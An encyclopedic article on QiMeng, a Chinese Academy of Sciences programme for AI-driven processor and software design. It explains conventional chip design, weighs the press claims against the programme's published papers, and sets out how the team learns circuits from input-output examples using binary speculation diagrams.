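# QiMeng, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' automated processor design system

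## What was released, and how a processor is normally designed

QiMeng is a research programme of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that aims to have artificial intelligence (AI) design processors and the basic software that runs on them. The academy's Institute of Computing Technology and Institute of Software run it. The name is a Chinese word for teaching a beginner the basics of a subject, and English-language reports often translate it as "enlightenment". So far the programme has produced two automatically designed central processing units (CPUs), a family of language models that write hardware code, and a set of tools that tune or translate software for particular chips. It also includes a plan to join these into one system.

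### The announcement

On 5 June 2025, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proposed "a novel system for fully automated hardware and software design of processor chips" in *QiMeng*, a preprint posted online without waiting for journal review. The proposed system has a language model specialised in chip design, the Large Processor Chip Model (LPCM), at its base, with software agents and practical applications above it. The researchers reported that several components were complete and left joining them to future work.

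The strength of the claim varies by source. On the project's website, *QiMeng*, the Intelligent Processor Research Center claims "performance comparable to that of human expertise". In November 2025 the World Internet Conference (2025), a Beijing-based organisation, said the project's performance "matches or even surpasses that of human expert design". This stronger claim combines very different comparisons. The software comparisons are with OpenBLAS and cuBLAS, hand-tuned mathematical libraries that programmers use today. The hardware comparisons are with the Intel 486SX, a version of the 486 designed in 1991, and the Arm Cortex-A53, a chip of the 2010s. The claim about CPUs therefore refers to human designs that are one or more chip generations old.

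Press coverage began on 10 June. TMTPost's *World’s First Fully AI-Designed Chip System “Qimeng” Officially Unveiled* (2025) described a system that covers the whole design process "with no manual intervention". Yeni Şafak's *Chinese researchers launch 1st AI-based automated processor chip design system* (2025) and The Asia Business Daily's *China Develops World's First AI-Based Automated Processor Chip Design System* both relayed a report in Global Times, a state-run Chinese newspaper. On 11 June, TechNode repeated the "world's first" label and attributed the comparison with human experts to the developer. None of these outlets cited a test by anyone outside the programme, so their coverage adds no independent evidence.

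Zhang and colleagues write in the preprint that "the current work is still in the first phase" of three, and that they made both CPUs without the LPCM. TechNode's readers could easily miss this, because its report goes straight from large AI models to a 32-bit CPU that the system completed in five hours. A search procedure, not a language model, designed that CPU by starting from a random circuit and repairing it step by step, and the team sent the chip to the factory in 2021. The *South China Morning Post*, in a report that SemiWiki reposted, also gave the team's estimate that QiMeng could finish a custom chip for self-driving cars in days, where human developers might need weeks. This is a forecast, and Zhang and colleagues do not list such a chip among the applications they have implemented.

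Much of what the 2025 paper presents predates the QiMeng name. Cheng, Jin and colleagues called the first CPU "CPU-AI" in *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023). By July 2024, the Institute of Computing Technology was calling it "Enlightenment-1", in *Breakthroughs in the State Key Laboratory of Processors* (2024), and it is now QiMeng-CPU-v1. A peer-reviewed account, *Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples*, appeared at the AI conference IJCAI in 2024.

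*Fully automated processor chip design*, a four-page Perspective by Zhang, Guo and colleagues in *National Science Review* (January 2026), discusses the motivation for such work and its open problems. It is an essay about the field, not a second launch. *Data-Driven Automated Processor Design*, a 2026 article by Guan, Cheng and colleagues from the same group, still describes the second CPU as matching the Cortex-A53.

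In the phrase "AI-based processor chip design system", "AI" describes the designer, not the chips. QiMeng's two CPUs are general-purpose processors, the kind that runs an operating system and ordinary programs, and the Institute of Computing Technology uses that term for the first of them. They are not AI accelerators, which are chips, such as Google's TPU, that specialise in the bulk arithmetic of neural networks. Some of the programme's software tools do write or translate routines for accelerators.

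### The team and Cambricon

Yunji Chen, who directs the State Key Laboratory of Processors at the Institute of Computing Technology, leads the work. He is the corresponding author of the 2025 system paper, which has 20 authors, two of them from the Institute of Software. Before the current enthusiasm for language models, *Chip Learning* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2022) argued that the world would soon need many kinds of specialised chip and that designing each by hand costs too much. It proposed replacing chip design with learning. A model would turn a plain description of what a chip should do into a finished layout, without human involvement or expert knowledge.

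The group has close ties to Cambricon Technologies, a Chinese designer of AI chips that shares its name with Cambricon-1, a deep-learning processor from the same institute. The 2023 CPU paper lists Cambricon as an affiliation for five of its nineteen authors. Four of them also listed the institute, including Rui Zhang, who became first author of the 2025 system paper. The fifth, Tianshi Chen, listed only the company. He is also a co-author of QiMeng-Xpiler, a tool in the programme that translates AI software from one make of chip to another. The system paper lists only academic affiliations.

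Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Startup Cambricon Is First Star Market Stock to Hit* (2026) reported that Cambricon's market value briefly reached 1 trillion yuan, about $147 billion, on 30 June 2026. The team's connection to Cambricon gives it access to professional chipmakers. But some of the people who reported the first CPU had a tie to a company that would gain from cheaper chip design, which is a reason to look for outside tests of the results.

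### From a specification to a chip

According to Chen and colleagues, a chip project takes 12 to 18 months from its start to the handover to the factory, and system designers, developers and test engineers work closely together throughout. The ordinary design process for one small part of a processor, the unit that adds two whole numbers, helps show what there is to automate.

The designers begin with a specification. Suppose the unit takes two 32-bit numbers, *a* and *b*, and returns the lowest 32 bits of their sum. Binary addition goes column by column, as on paper. Each column takes one digit of *a*, one digit of *b* and the carry from the column to its right, and gives a digit of the sum and a carry for the next column. There are only eight cases:

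| a | b | carry in | sum | carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A list like this, with the correct output for every possible input, is called a truth table. The full 32-bit adder has 64 input bits, so its truth table has 2⁶⁴ rows.

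Next an engineer writes the function in a hardware description language (HDL), a formal language for circuits. In Verilog, a common one, the adder takes a single line:

`assign sum = a + b;`

This looks like software but describes wiring. Whenever *a* or *b* changes, *sum* changes with it. One line is enough because design software comes with ready-made circuits for addition. It has none for a processor's control logic, so engineers have to specify how the circuit tells one instruction from another, where the numbers come from, and what happens when an outside device interrupts. Some teams write in C or C++ and use a program to convert that into Verilog, but people still have to write the original code.

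Verification starts as soon as there is code and continues through every later stage. For the adder, a simulator runs the code on pairs of numbers and compares the results with the right answers. Trying all 2⁶⁴ pairs at a billion per second would take about 585 years, so engineers test a sample that includes awkward cases, such as a carry that travels through all 32 columns. They can also use formal verification, in which software proves that a circuit meets a formal specification for every input.

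According to Cheng and colleagues, Intel ran a billion tests of 10,000 instructions each on its Pentium 4. They also note that after a missed fault in Intel's Atom C2000 processor came to light in 2017, Cisco alone prepared $125 million to replace affected products.

Once the code passes, a logic-synthesis program turns it into gates, tiny circuits that each compute a simple function such as AND, OR or exclusive or (XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1). The program first simplifies the logic and then maps it onto the kinds of gate that the chosen factory can make. A textbook circuit for one column of the adder needs five gates:

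- sum = (a XOR b) XOR carry-in
- carry-out = (a AND b) OR (carry-in AND (a XOR b))

Connecting 32 five-gate, one-bit adders in a row makes a 32-bit adder with 160 gates. It is small but slow, because a carry may have to pass through every column before the last digit is right. Other adders are faster because they compute the carries in parallel, but they need more gates and usually more power. Chip designers face this trade-off throughout a design and call it PPA, for performance, power and area. Synthesis produces a netlist, which lists the gates and the connections between them.

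In the next stage, physical design, engineers and their software divide up the chip's area, position the gates, build the network that distributes the clock signal and route the wires. The adder's gates should sit close together, because long wires add delay. Chen and colleagues point out that this stage contains NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly, so the software looks for a good layout rather than the best one.

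The team then sends the finished layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. The chip is manufactured, packaged, mounted on a circuit board and tested. If the team finds an error in the adder's logic only at this stage, it may have to pay for a second manufacturing run.

### What software already does

The commercial software used for these steps is called electronic design automation (EDA). Zhang and colleagues list logic synthesis, formal verification, placement and routing among the tasks that existing tools automate. Engineers still set the targets and repeat steps when a block turns out too slow or too large. According to Zhang and colleagues, the tasks that nobody has fully automated include logic design, extending an instruction set and adapting the software tools that a new chip needs.

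Writing the hardware code takes up much of the time spent designing a processor. Zhang and colleagues, citing NVIDIA, put it at more than 70% of the development cycle. Cheng and colleagues also call it the key bottleneck, and they report about 5,000 hours of human work for a CPU equivalent to theirs, compared with less than five hours for their method. This compares human labour with a program's running time and leaves out the years spent inventing the method.

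QiMeng's CPU work targets this bottleneck. The Intelligent Processor Research Center describes the aim as automating "the front-end of an entire CPU", where front-end design means the work from the specification to a description of the chip's logic. The back end, from logic to layout, is separate, and Cheng and colleagues write that existing EDA tools, such as Synopsys's Design Compiler, can further optimise the circuit their method generates. "Fully automated" therefore refers to the step that takes engineers the most time, which falls short of the goal Chen and colleagues set in 2022 of full automation from a plain request to a finished layout.

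### Registers, instructions and speed

The adder has no memory, so its output depends only on its current inputs. Engineers call such circuits combinational logic. A processor also has to store values, such as intermediate results and the address of the next instruction. It keeps them in registers, small stores that hold their value until a clock signal ticks and then take in a new one. If the adder's output goes into a register, and the register's value comes back as the input *a*, the circuit keeps a running total, adding *b* at every tick.

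The ticks must be far enough apart for the slowest chain of gates to settle. If that chain is the adder and it takes 5 nanoseconds, the clock can tick at most 200 million times a second, or 200 megahertz (MHz).

A processor has the same form as the running total. Registers hold its current state, and combinational logic works out the next state from that and the incoming data. Cheng and colleagues count the contents of the registers as extra inputs, which makes the entire CPU a Boolean function, a rule from 0s and 1s to 0s and 1s. In principle, one could write it out as a truth table like the one above, but far longer.

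The entries in that table depend on the instruction set, the list of commands a processor must be able to carry out. The Chinese Academy of Sciences compares it to a dictionary that the chip uses to interpret software. Intel and AMD control the x86 instruction set, charge for it and forbid changes. RISC-V, which both QiMeng CPUs use, is open to anyone. Its add instruction specifies two registers to read and one to write, and the adder computes the sum. Because the specification is public, programmers have written simulators that compute the correct result of each instruction, so a design team can easily get plenty of correct answers.

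Before paying for a tape-out, a team will often test its design on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire by loading a new configuration. An FPGA runs the logic far faster than a software simulator, fast enough to start an operating system. It is a poor guide to the finished chip's speed, size or power use, since its adjustable wiring adds delay and its clock usually has to run slower. The number of clock cycles a program needs carries over well, provided that the memory around the processor behaves the same way. To estimate the manufactured chip's speed, engineers have to combine that count with an estimated clock rate.

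The usual measure here is cycles per instruction (CPI), the average number of ticks a processor spends on one instruction:

running time = number of instructions × CPI ÷ clock rate

A program of one million instructions, at an average of 2 clock cycles per instruction (CPI) and a clock rate of 200 MHz, takes 10 milliseconds. Halving the CPI saves as much time as doubling the clock rate. A superscalar processor, such as QiMeng-CPU-v2, can start several instructions in the same clock cycle, so its CPI can fall below 1.

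Zhang and colleagues base both of their hardware comparisons, with the Intel 486 and the Cortex-A53, on Dhrystone, a small test program that Reinhold Weicker wrote in 1984. It consists of whole-number arithmetic, comparisons and the copying of text, and the score is the number of times per second that a processor completes the program's main loop. Engineers usually divide this by 1,757, the score of the VAX 11/780, a 1970s minicomputer that the industry treated as running one million instructions per second (1 MIPS). The result is given in DMIPS, so a processor that completes 17,570 loops per second scores 10 DMIPS.

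The score depends on both the quality of a chip's design and the speed of its clock. A chip that reaches 10 DMIPS at 10 MHz and another that reaches 10 DMIPS at 300 MHz are equally fast on this test, but the second needs thirty times as many clock ticks for the same work. Engineers therefore also quote DMIPS per MHz, which comes closer to measuring the design alone. Dhrystone is also a limited test of newer processors because the whole program fits into their fast built-in memory, so the score leaves out the waiting for main memory that slows down many larger programs.

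## The published plan and how much of it exists

The 2025 system paper is mostly a design document. In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues write that they "construct" the LPCM and "develop" two software agents on top of it, but later they list training the LPCM and completing both agents as future work. By then they had a set of separate tools, which they present as early parts of the larger system.

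### Four obstacles

The plan responds to four reasons why a general-purpose language model cannot simply design a processor.

One problem is that much of the relevant knowledge takes the form of graphs, meaning points joined by links, while a language model handles text as one long sequence. Zhang and colleagues give the examples of a program's syntax tree and the diagrams that show how data and control move through a design. A graph can be written out as text, but linked points may then end up far apart. If a netlist for the 32-bit adder lists all the XOR gates before the AND gates, two gates that share a wire could be dozens of lines apart. In a processor with millions of gates, they could be millions of lines apart.

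Training data are also scarce. Developers train general models on petabytes of text, whereas open-source sites such as GitHub hold only terabytes of software and hardware code. One public collection that Zhang and colleagues cite has 80.6 million samples of Python and 1.91 million of Verilog. Most of this material covers a single stage of design. A model that handles every stage would need to learn from records that follow one chip from the request through the code and the gates to the layout, and these are even rarer.

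A processor's code must also be almost free of errors, even though it runs to hundreds of thousands of lines. In an essay on AI and chip research, 陈 (Chen), *人工智能将彻底改变处理器芯片研究*, Yunji Chen calculates that a processor handling one instruction per tick at 1 gigahertz would make a mistake every second if it got one instruction in a billion wrong. By comparison, Chen writes, programmers expect an assistant such as GitHub Copilot to write about 100 lines at a time and to be right a little over 90% of the time. In their 2026 Perspective, Zhang and colleagues put the standard for Intel's Pentium 4 at 99.99999999999%, or one error in ten trillion. For this figure they cite a paper on AlphaCode, a DeepMind program that writes code, rather than a document from Intel.

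The last obstacle is the number of possible designs. A circuit with *n* input bits has a truth table of 2ⁿ rows, and each output bit can be 0 or 1 in each row. The adder, with 64 input bits and 32 output bits, is therefore one of 2 to the power (32 × 2⁶⁴) possible functions, a number with more than 10²⁰ digits. For a 32-bit CPU, Zhang and colleagues give 10 to the power 10⁵⁴⁰, which this kind of count reaches at somewhat under 1,800 input bits. The number rules out blind search, but it is a poor guide to how hard the design problem is for anyone with some knowledge of the subject, since an engineer can write `a + b` without looking at the other functions.

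### The Large Processor Chip Model

Zhang and colleagues want the LPCM to accept specifications that combine text and diagrams. A graph neural network would first process each diagram as a graph. It would assign a list of numbers to every point and repeatedly mix each list with those of the neighbouring points, so that the result reflects how the points are connected. A further round of training, called contrastive learning, would make the numbers for a diagram more similar to those for its own written description and less similar to those for other descriptions.

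The LPCM would also produce graphs, such as circuit diagrams and chip layouts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it could write a graph in a special text format, which risks losing information about the connections, or produce a list of numbers that a second model turns into a graph. They also suggest using the Binary Speculation Diagram (BSD), the decision graph from which the team generated its CPUs. They do not choose among these options. They also give no base model, number of parameters, training cost or test score for the LPCM, all of which one would expect if the model existed.

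The team would have to create the missing linked records as part of its training plan. It would collect data separately for six stages: mathematical libraries, the core of the operating system, compilers (which translate programs into a processor's instructions), logic design, circuit design and physical design. It would then train one model per stage and run the models in sequence, feeding each model's output to the next. On the hardware side, a finished record for the adder would link the request to add two 32-bit numbers, the line of Verilog, the netlist of gates and the layout.

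The LPCM would learn from these records as worked solutions, treating the intermediate stages as reasoning steps. Training would begin with short, simple designs and move on to harder ones. Finally, reinforcement learning would reward the model whenever its designs passed automatic tests.

Errors can also carry over from one model in the chain to the next. If each of the six models were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, only about 53% of the records would be right from end to end. Zhang and colleagues describe automatic tests for the final step of training but no filter for the generated records. In the Perspective, they suggest that language models could summarise and cross-check design material to produce better training data, and they cite CodeV-R1, one of the programme's models for writing Verilog, as an example. CodeV-R1 covers only one stage, and it is an open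 question whether the same approach would keep errors out of records that span six.

Zhang and colleagues do not expect training alone to be enough, because language models hallucinate and can process only a limited amount of text at once. They therefore plan two feedback loops that run while the LPCM is in use.

The inner loop is for correctness. At certain points in its reasoning, the model would call a verification tool to check the design so far. If the tool found an error, the model would go back to the last step that had passed and use the error message to regenerate the next one.

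The outer loop is meant to improve the design's performance. Starting from a first working design, the model would propose several changes, each of which becomes a branch of a search tree. It would predict how well each branch would perform, test some on real hardware, discard the poor ones and propose further changes to the best. The search would stop when it reached a fixed budget or the gains levelled off.

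### The Hardware Design Agent

An agent here is a program that lets a language model call other software and act on the results. The Hardware Design Agent would apply the two loops to chips, and the outer loop would search through ways to split a chip into modules.

If someone asked for a small RISC-V processor, the agent would start with the whole processor as a single block, and the LPCM would propose ways to divide it. One proposal might separate the unit that decodes instructions from the unit that does arithmetic. Another might also split the arithmetic unit in two so that it can start one operation before finishing the last. Both could produce a correct processor, but one might be much faster. The agent would drop the divisions that looked slow and split the others further until it had complete lists of modules.

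For each module on a list, the inner loop would then run as follows:

1. The LPCM works out what the module has to do and writes HDL code for it.
2. The agent converts the code into a BSD.
3. It simulates the BSD on a sample of inputs and compares the outputs with the module's truth table.
4. Where an output is wrong, it splits the faulty part of the graph into finer cases and returns to step 3.

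When all the modules had passed, the agent would put them together and measure the whole design. It would save the result for later projects, then go back up the tree and try another division.

Step 3 needs a source of correct answers. Public simulators provide them for a complete RISC-V processor, but there is no simulator for a module that the agent has only just defined, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain where its truth table would come from. If the LPCM misunderstood the request when working out the module's function, the module could pass its own test and still be wrong. The error might not appear until someone tested the assembled processor.

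Zhang and colleagues want this agent to turn a specification into a physical layout without the usual separation into logic, circuit and physical design. Chen explains in the essay that people divide the work into stages because nobody can search the whole design space at once, but each stage discards options that might have proved valuable later. Chen compares this with Go, in which the program AlphaGo found moves that human players had overlooked.

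The comparison with Go makes processor design look easier than it is. A Go program can play an enormous number of games quickly, and the rules determine who won. Judging a chip takes long simulations, and its speed and power can only be estimated until it is manufactured. The plan is also least developed where it would go beyond front-end design. The agent's two loops, as Zhang and colleagues describe them, have no step that places gates or routes wires.

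### The Software Design Agent

A new processor is of little use until operating systems, compilers and libraries run well on it. For RISC-V this is a large task because chip designers can choose among nearly 100 optional extensions to the instruction set. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the openEuler operating system. Developers would have to check its more than 10,000 code repositories and 4 million files against the various combinations of extensions.

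The Software Design Agent would take an existing program and produce a version that runs correctly and fast on the new chip. Its inner loop handles correctness:

1. A language model writes many rough versions of the program for the new chip.
2. The agent runs tests on the most promising ones and traces their execution to find the smallest piece of code that is wrong.
3. A solver, such as Microsoft's Z3, works out a replacement for that piece. A solver is a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, or shows that there are none.
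4. The agent tests the repaired version and repeats the process until it behaves like the original.

A language model might have to adapt a routine written for a chip that processes 32 numbers at a time to one that processes 64. It may get the overall structure right but make a mistake in the arithmetic that determines where each batch starts. Language models often make such mistakes, but a solver can find the right expression if the faulty piece is small. Zhang and colleagues concede that such solvers do not handle large programs well, so the agent first has to narrow the error down.

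The outer loop uses Monte Carlo tree search to improve speed. The search tries sequences of changes, spending more time on those that have done well so far while still sampling others. The language model suggests which changes are worth trying on a given chip, and measured running times show whether they help.

Checking is easier for the software agent than for the hardware agent because it has an original program to compare against. It can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results, though passing such tests does not prove that the two programs agree on every input.

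### A roadmap in three phases

Each layer of QiMeng depends on the others. The LPCM needs design data that hardly exist, the agents need the LPCM, and the applications need both. Zhang and colleagues propose to get around this by building the system from the top down first.

In phase one, the team uses a general-purpose language model in place of the LPCM to build individual applications, such as a tool that tunes an operating system. The parts of these tools then go into the two agents, and the tools' output becomes training data for the LPCM. In phase two, the team works from the bottom up, rebuilding the agents on the trained LPCM and redoing the applications, which should give better designs and so better data. Phase three alternates between the two directions, and Zhang and colleagues hope that the system will then improve itself. They cite John von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing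 automata as an inspiration.

The planned self-improvement works through training data. Better designs become better training examples, and a model trained on them produces better designs. The plan does not require the LPCM to run on QiMeng's processors, so a faster chip would not by itself speed up the cycle.

For the cycle to work, the model has to learn something new in each round. The verification tools and speed measurements could make this possible, because they come from outside the model and can separate good designs from bad ones. But a model that trains on its own successes may get better at the kinds of design it can already produce and learn little about the rest. Zhang and colleagues report no experiment that runs the full system through even one round, so there is no evidence yet on which effect would be stronger.

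### What the team had built by 2025

In June 2025 the programme was still in phase one. It had produced tools in six areas: front-end design, HDL generation, operating-system configuration, compilers, the translation of AI programs between chips, and fast mathematical libraries. Zhang and colleagues write that the phase still required combining the existing parts into complete agents and generating the data to train the LPCM.

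Zhang and colleagues write that they developed these applications by "leveraging" the LPCM and the agents, but several of the applications came first. The first CPU was sent for manufacture in 2021, and AutoOS, which tunes the Linux kernel, appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2024. The wording is consistent with the roadmap, because in phase one "LPCM" can refer to any language model used in its place. The finished tools that use a language model rely on either a general-purpose one or one that the team has trained further for a single task.

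The team designed the CPUs without the planned Large Processor Chip Model (LPCM). The verify-and-repair loop alone produced QiMeng-CPU-v1. For QiMeng-CPU-v2, the team added a search over ways to divide the processor's work. The search uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse option to avoid getting stuck, whereas the plan calls for the LPCM to propose options. In a separate project, the team automated pipelining, which splits the work on each instruction into steps so that several instructions can be in progress at once. Zhang and colleagues report 37% higher throughput than manually designed pipelines.

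The programme's CodeV models write hardware code from plain-language descriptions, which is step 1 of the hardware agent's inner loop, but the team had not yet connected them to the BSD repair in the later steps. This is the most important gap on the hardware side because a working Hardware Design Agent would need both. The code CodeV writes is not guaranteed to be correct, and the BSD method can correct a large circuit but has to start from examples of correct behaviour.

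The software side is further along. In QiMeng-Xpiler, the translator of AI software, a language model writes rough versions, a solver repairs them, and tree search looks for faster ones. This applies the whole design of the Software Design Agent to one kind of program, while the other tools use parts of it. But Zhang and colleagues write that the agent so far relies mainly on the language models' understanding of text, and they leave graphs for later.

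In the essay, which followed a seminar series that ended in January 2025, Chen writes that human experts still have to step in to balance speed, power and area. Chen also recommends starting the automatic design cycle from good open-source processors designed by people, because the starting point has a large effect on what a search finds. This is a more modest idea of automation than growing a CPU from a random circuit. Chen expects AI to overtake human designers of specialised AI chips and graphics processors fairly soon, but to take longer with general-purpose CPUs.

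### A demonstration on a graphics accelerator

A companion paper, *Large Processor Chip Model* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), has the only worked example of the whole flow. It describes three levels of automation. At level 1, people make the main decisions and a language model helps with code and settings. At level 2, agents complete some tasks by themselves. At level 3, which the system paper is about, a person states a goal and the model does the rest.

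Chang and colleagues tried the flow on 3D Gaussian splatting, a way of drawing three-dimensional scenes as large numbers of soft-edged blobs. They limited the chip to 6 square millimetres and 2 watts. One agent searched GitHub for a suitable program, and another picked the calculations that would gain most from dedicated hardware. Other agents added new instructions for those calculations, compared possible layouts of processing units and memory, and wrote the hardware code. The resulting design measures 5.24 square millimetres and uses 1.2 watts. By their analysis, it runs 1.41 times as fast as an NVIDIA A100, a large graphics processor for data centres.

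The example shows that a series of agents can carry one design from software to hardware code. It is weaker evidence of design skill, because Chang and colleagues report no manufactured chip and a circuit built for one algorithm has a natural advantage over a processor that must run many. They also place the demonstration at level 1, where a general model such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek can take the place of a trained LPCM.

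Their other ratings are harder to follow. They rate their compiler work at level 2 and write that their HDL generation is "currently" at level 3, which they define as a fully trained model that handles text and diagrams without human help. But Zhang and colleagues, at the same institute and in the same year, write that such a model has yet to be trained.

### Later publications

The Perspective in *National Science Review*, published online on 29 November 2025, is more cautious than the system paper. In it, Zhang and colleagues present a "potential framework" and write that a language model for chip design "should be trained". They do not name the LPCM or mention the two agents or the three phases. They list three obstacles instead of four. Understanding the specification now comes first and includes the shortage of data, and they omit the difficulty with graphs. Automatic repair and performance-guided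 search remain.

The planned role of existing design software has also changed. In the system paper, the hardware agent was to bypass the conventional design stages. In the Perspective, Zhang and colleagues write that their approach does not conflict with the usual EDA process and that existing tools can handle logic optimisation, gate placement, performance evaluation and verification. This aim is more practical, since these tools already work, but it gives up some of the advantage promised from searching across all the stages at once. The Perspective does not prove that the team has dropped the larger plan, but it contains no sign of progress towards the LPCM.

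That same week, the World Internet Conference attributed QiMeng's results, including both CPUs, to the LPCM and the agents, as if these were already in use. The team's account of how it made the CPUs contradicts this.

In December 2025, the project's website listed no trained LPCM or complete agent. The team had added more separate tools, including two new methods for training models to write Verilog and one for generating fast routines for graphics processors. *QiMeng-ChipV-RTL* (2026), released in February, is another method for writing Verilog, this time for whole reusable blocks of a chip.

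The table shows the status of each part. No part is "integrated" yet, which would require it to work with a trained LPCM and the rest of its agent.

| Part of the plan | Status | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Trained LPCM | Proposed | Other language models stand in for it |
| Graph input and output | Proposed | The software tools rely mainly on text |
| Training data linked across design stages | Proposed | Generated data for single stages, as for CodeV-R1 |
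| Hardware code from plain descriptions | Built separately | The CodeV models |
| Verify-and-repair loop for circuits | Built separately | QiMeng-CPU-v1, without a language model |
| Search over ways to divide a processor | Built separately | QiMeng-CPU-v2, which combines it with the repair loop but uses no language model |
| Search for faster software | Built separately | AutoOS and the library generators |
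| Solver-based repair of software | Built separately | QiMeng-Xpiler, which combines it with a search for speed |
| Complete Hardware Design Agent | Proposed | Parts only |
| Complete Software Design Agent | Proposed | Parts only; QiMeng-Xpiler comes closest |
| Self-improvement cycle | Proposed | No completed round |

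## The theory of learning a circuit from examples

The verify-and-repair loop behind QiMeng-CPU-v1 needs only an oracle, which is computer scientists' term for a source of correct answers. The oracle can be, for example, a software simulator or an existing chip with the same instruction set. The loop starts without any description of the circuit it has to produce.

### The problem

Cheng and colleagues define the task using an oracle φ that takes *n* bits and returns *m* bits. A program may query the oracle on at most *N* inputs, and must then build a Boolean function ψ that matches φ on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, where ε is close to zero. The two functions match on an input only if all *m* output bits are the same. For an adder of two 8-bit numbers, *n* is 16 and *m* is 9, because the sum can need a ninth bit.

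The definition does not guarantee that anyone can solve the problem. If an oracle's truth table were random, no method could use the answers to *N* questions to predict the remaining rows better than chance. Learning from examples works only if the circuit is regular enough for a sample of its behaviour to reveal the rest. Processors are very regular. For example, an add instruction does the same thing whichever registers it uses.

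The Institute of Computing Technology traces this work to a problem that the logician Alonzo Church posed in 1957. *Constructing Winning Strategies in Infinite Games* (Thomas, 2007) quotes Church's request for "a circuit that satisfies the given requirement", or a finding that no such circuit exists. In a tutorial on the problem, Thomas credits Büchi and Landweber with solving it in 1969 for requirements written in a certain formal logic. Church's problem starts from a complete logical statement of what the circuit must do, and a solution meets that statement for every input. QiMeng starts from examples, which removes the work of writing the statement, but it tolerates a small fraction of errors and so doesn't guarantee a correct output for every input.

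### Decision diagrams

The method stores a circuit as a variant of the binary decision diagram (BDD), which represents a Boolean function. Each node tests one input bit and has two branches, one for 0 and one for 1. Following the branches that match a given input leads to the output, which is 0 or 1.

For example, a three-input multiplexer has a selector bit *s* and two data bits *a* and *b*, and it outputs *a* if *s* is 0 and *b* if *s* is 1. Its truth table has eight rows, but a BDD needs only three nodes. The top node tests *s* and branches to a node that tests *a* and a node that tests *b*.

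BDDs save space mainly by sharing. If two branches lead to the same remaining function, the diagram stores that function once and both branches point to it. The order of the tests determines how much sharing is possible. To check whether two 32-bit numbers are equal, a diagram that compares them bit by bit needs 96 nodes. A diagram that reads all of one number before the other needs more than four billion, because it must keep a separate branch for every value the first number could have.

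For some functions, such as multiplying two numbers, the diagram grows exponentially with the length of the inputs, whatever the order of the tests. The version of RISC-V that the team chose for its first CPU has no multiply instruction, so this case did not arise. In *Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples*, the team writes that BDDs reduce the description of general Boolean functions from exponential to polynomial size. That is true of many useful functions but not of Boolean functions in general. Claude Shannon showed that almost all Boolean functions need circuits of exponential size, as Aaronson recalls in *Oracles Are Subtle But Not Malicious*.

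### Guess, sample and split

The usual ways of building a BDD start from a formula or a complete truth table, and here there is neither. The team's solution is the Binary Speculation Diagram (BSD), a BDD in which unfinished parts are replaced by a guess that the output is always 0 or always 1. The program builds it as follows:

1. For each output bit, start with a single leaf that holds a constant guess.
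2. Sample inputs that reach the leaf and ask the oracle for the correct outputs. If they are all 0 or all 1, keep that constant.
3. If the outputs disagree, pick an input bit *x* and split the leaf in two.
4. Treat the new leaves in the same way, and continue until the whole circuit passes its tests.

Step 3 uses an identity that George Boole published in 1854:

F = (not x)·F₀ + x·F₁

Here F₀ is the function F with *x* fixed at 0, F₁ is F with *x* fixed at 1, the dot means AND, and the plus sign means OR. The identity is exact, so all the error comes from the guesses at the leaves and none from the splits.

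Suppose the oracle is the multiplexer, and the program has only samples of its inputs and outputs. Half of the eight inputs give 1, so any constant guess is right 50% of the time. Because the samples include both outputs, the program has to split, and in Cheng and colleagues' method it splits on the bit that raises accuracy the most. Splitting on *s* would gain nothing, because the output is still 1 half the time on each side. Splitting on *a* raises accuracy to 75%, because the output is 0 in three cases out of four when *a* is 0, and 1 in three cases out of four when *a* is 1. Splitting on *b* would do equally well, but suppose the program picks *a*.

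| Step | State of the diagram | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | One leaf, guess 0 | 50% |
| Split on *a* | Guess 0 if *a* = 0, guess 1 if *a* = 1 | 75% |
| Split both leaves on *s* | If *s* = 0, the output is known to equal *a*; if *s* = 1, two leaves remain uncertain | 75% |
| Merge the two uncertain leaves | Both give the same outputs, so one leaf replaces them | 75% |
| Split on *b* | The output is 0 if *b* = 0 and 1 if *b* = 1 | 100% |

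Every leaf is now constant, so the diagram is complete. Written as a formula, the diagram is (not a)·s·b + a·(not s) + a·s·b, which simplifies to (not s)·a + s·b, the definition of a multiplexer.

The finished diagram has four nodes, one more than necessary, because the rule for choosing a bit passed over the selector. On larger functions, such short-sighted choices can add many more unnecessary nodes. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2019), in *Top-down induction of decision trees*, analysed a similar rule, which always splits on the bit whose reversal most often changes the output. They proved that for some functions with a small exact decision tree, the rule builds an exponentially larger one. They also give the example of a function that is the XOR of two of its many input bits. Neither bit predicts the output by itself, so a rule that looks for the best single predictor cannot distinguish them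 from the irrelevant bits and may build an enormous tree before it does better than guessing.

Blanc and colleagues' results show that picking the best split each time does not guarantee a compact circuit. They studied trees, which cannot merge branches, so the results do not prove that a BSD must grow as badly. The QiMeng team relies on merging to keep the circuit compact.

### Boolean distance and merging

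A processor has many output bits, and a separate diagram for each would repeat a great deal of logic. Before each round of splits, the program therefore groups outputs that seem likely to share parts. It measures the likely sharing with a quantity called Boolean distance:

Dist(f, g) = C(f) + C(g) − C(f and g together)

C is the size of the circuit a function needs. The distance is the number of nodes saved by building *f* and *g* together. Despite the name, a larger distance means the functions are more alike.

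Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with the 8-bit adder. A diagram for the final carry has 23 nodes and one for the top digit of the 8-bit sum has 43, but a diagram for both has only 46, so their Boolean distance is 20. The combined diagram saves nodes because both outputs depend on the carry from the seven lower columns, which has a 20-node diagram. The final carry and a digit from the middle of the sum have a distance of only 11, so the program would pair the final carry with the top digit instead.

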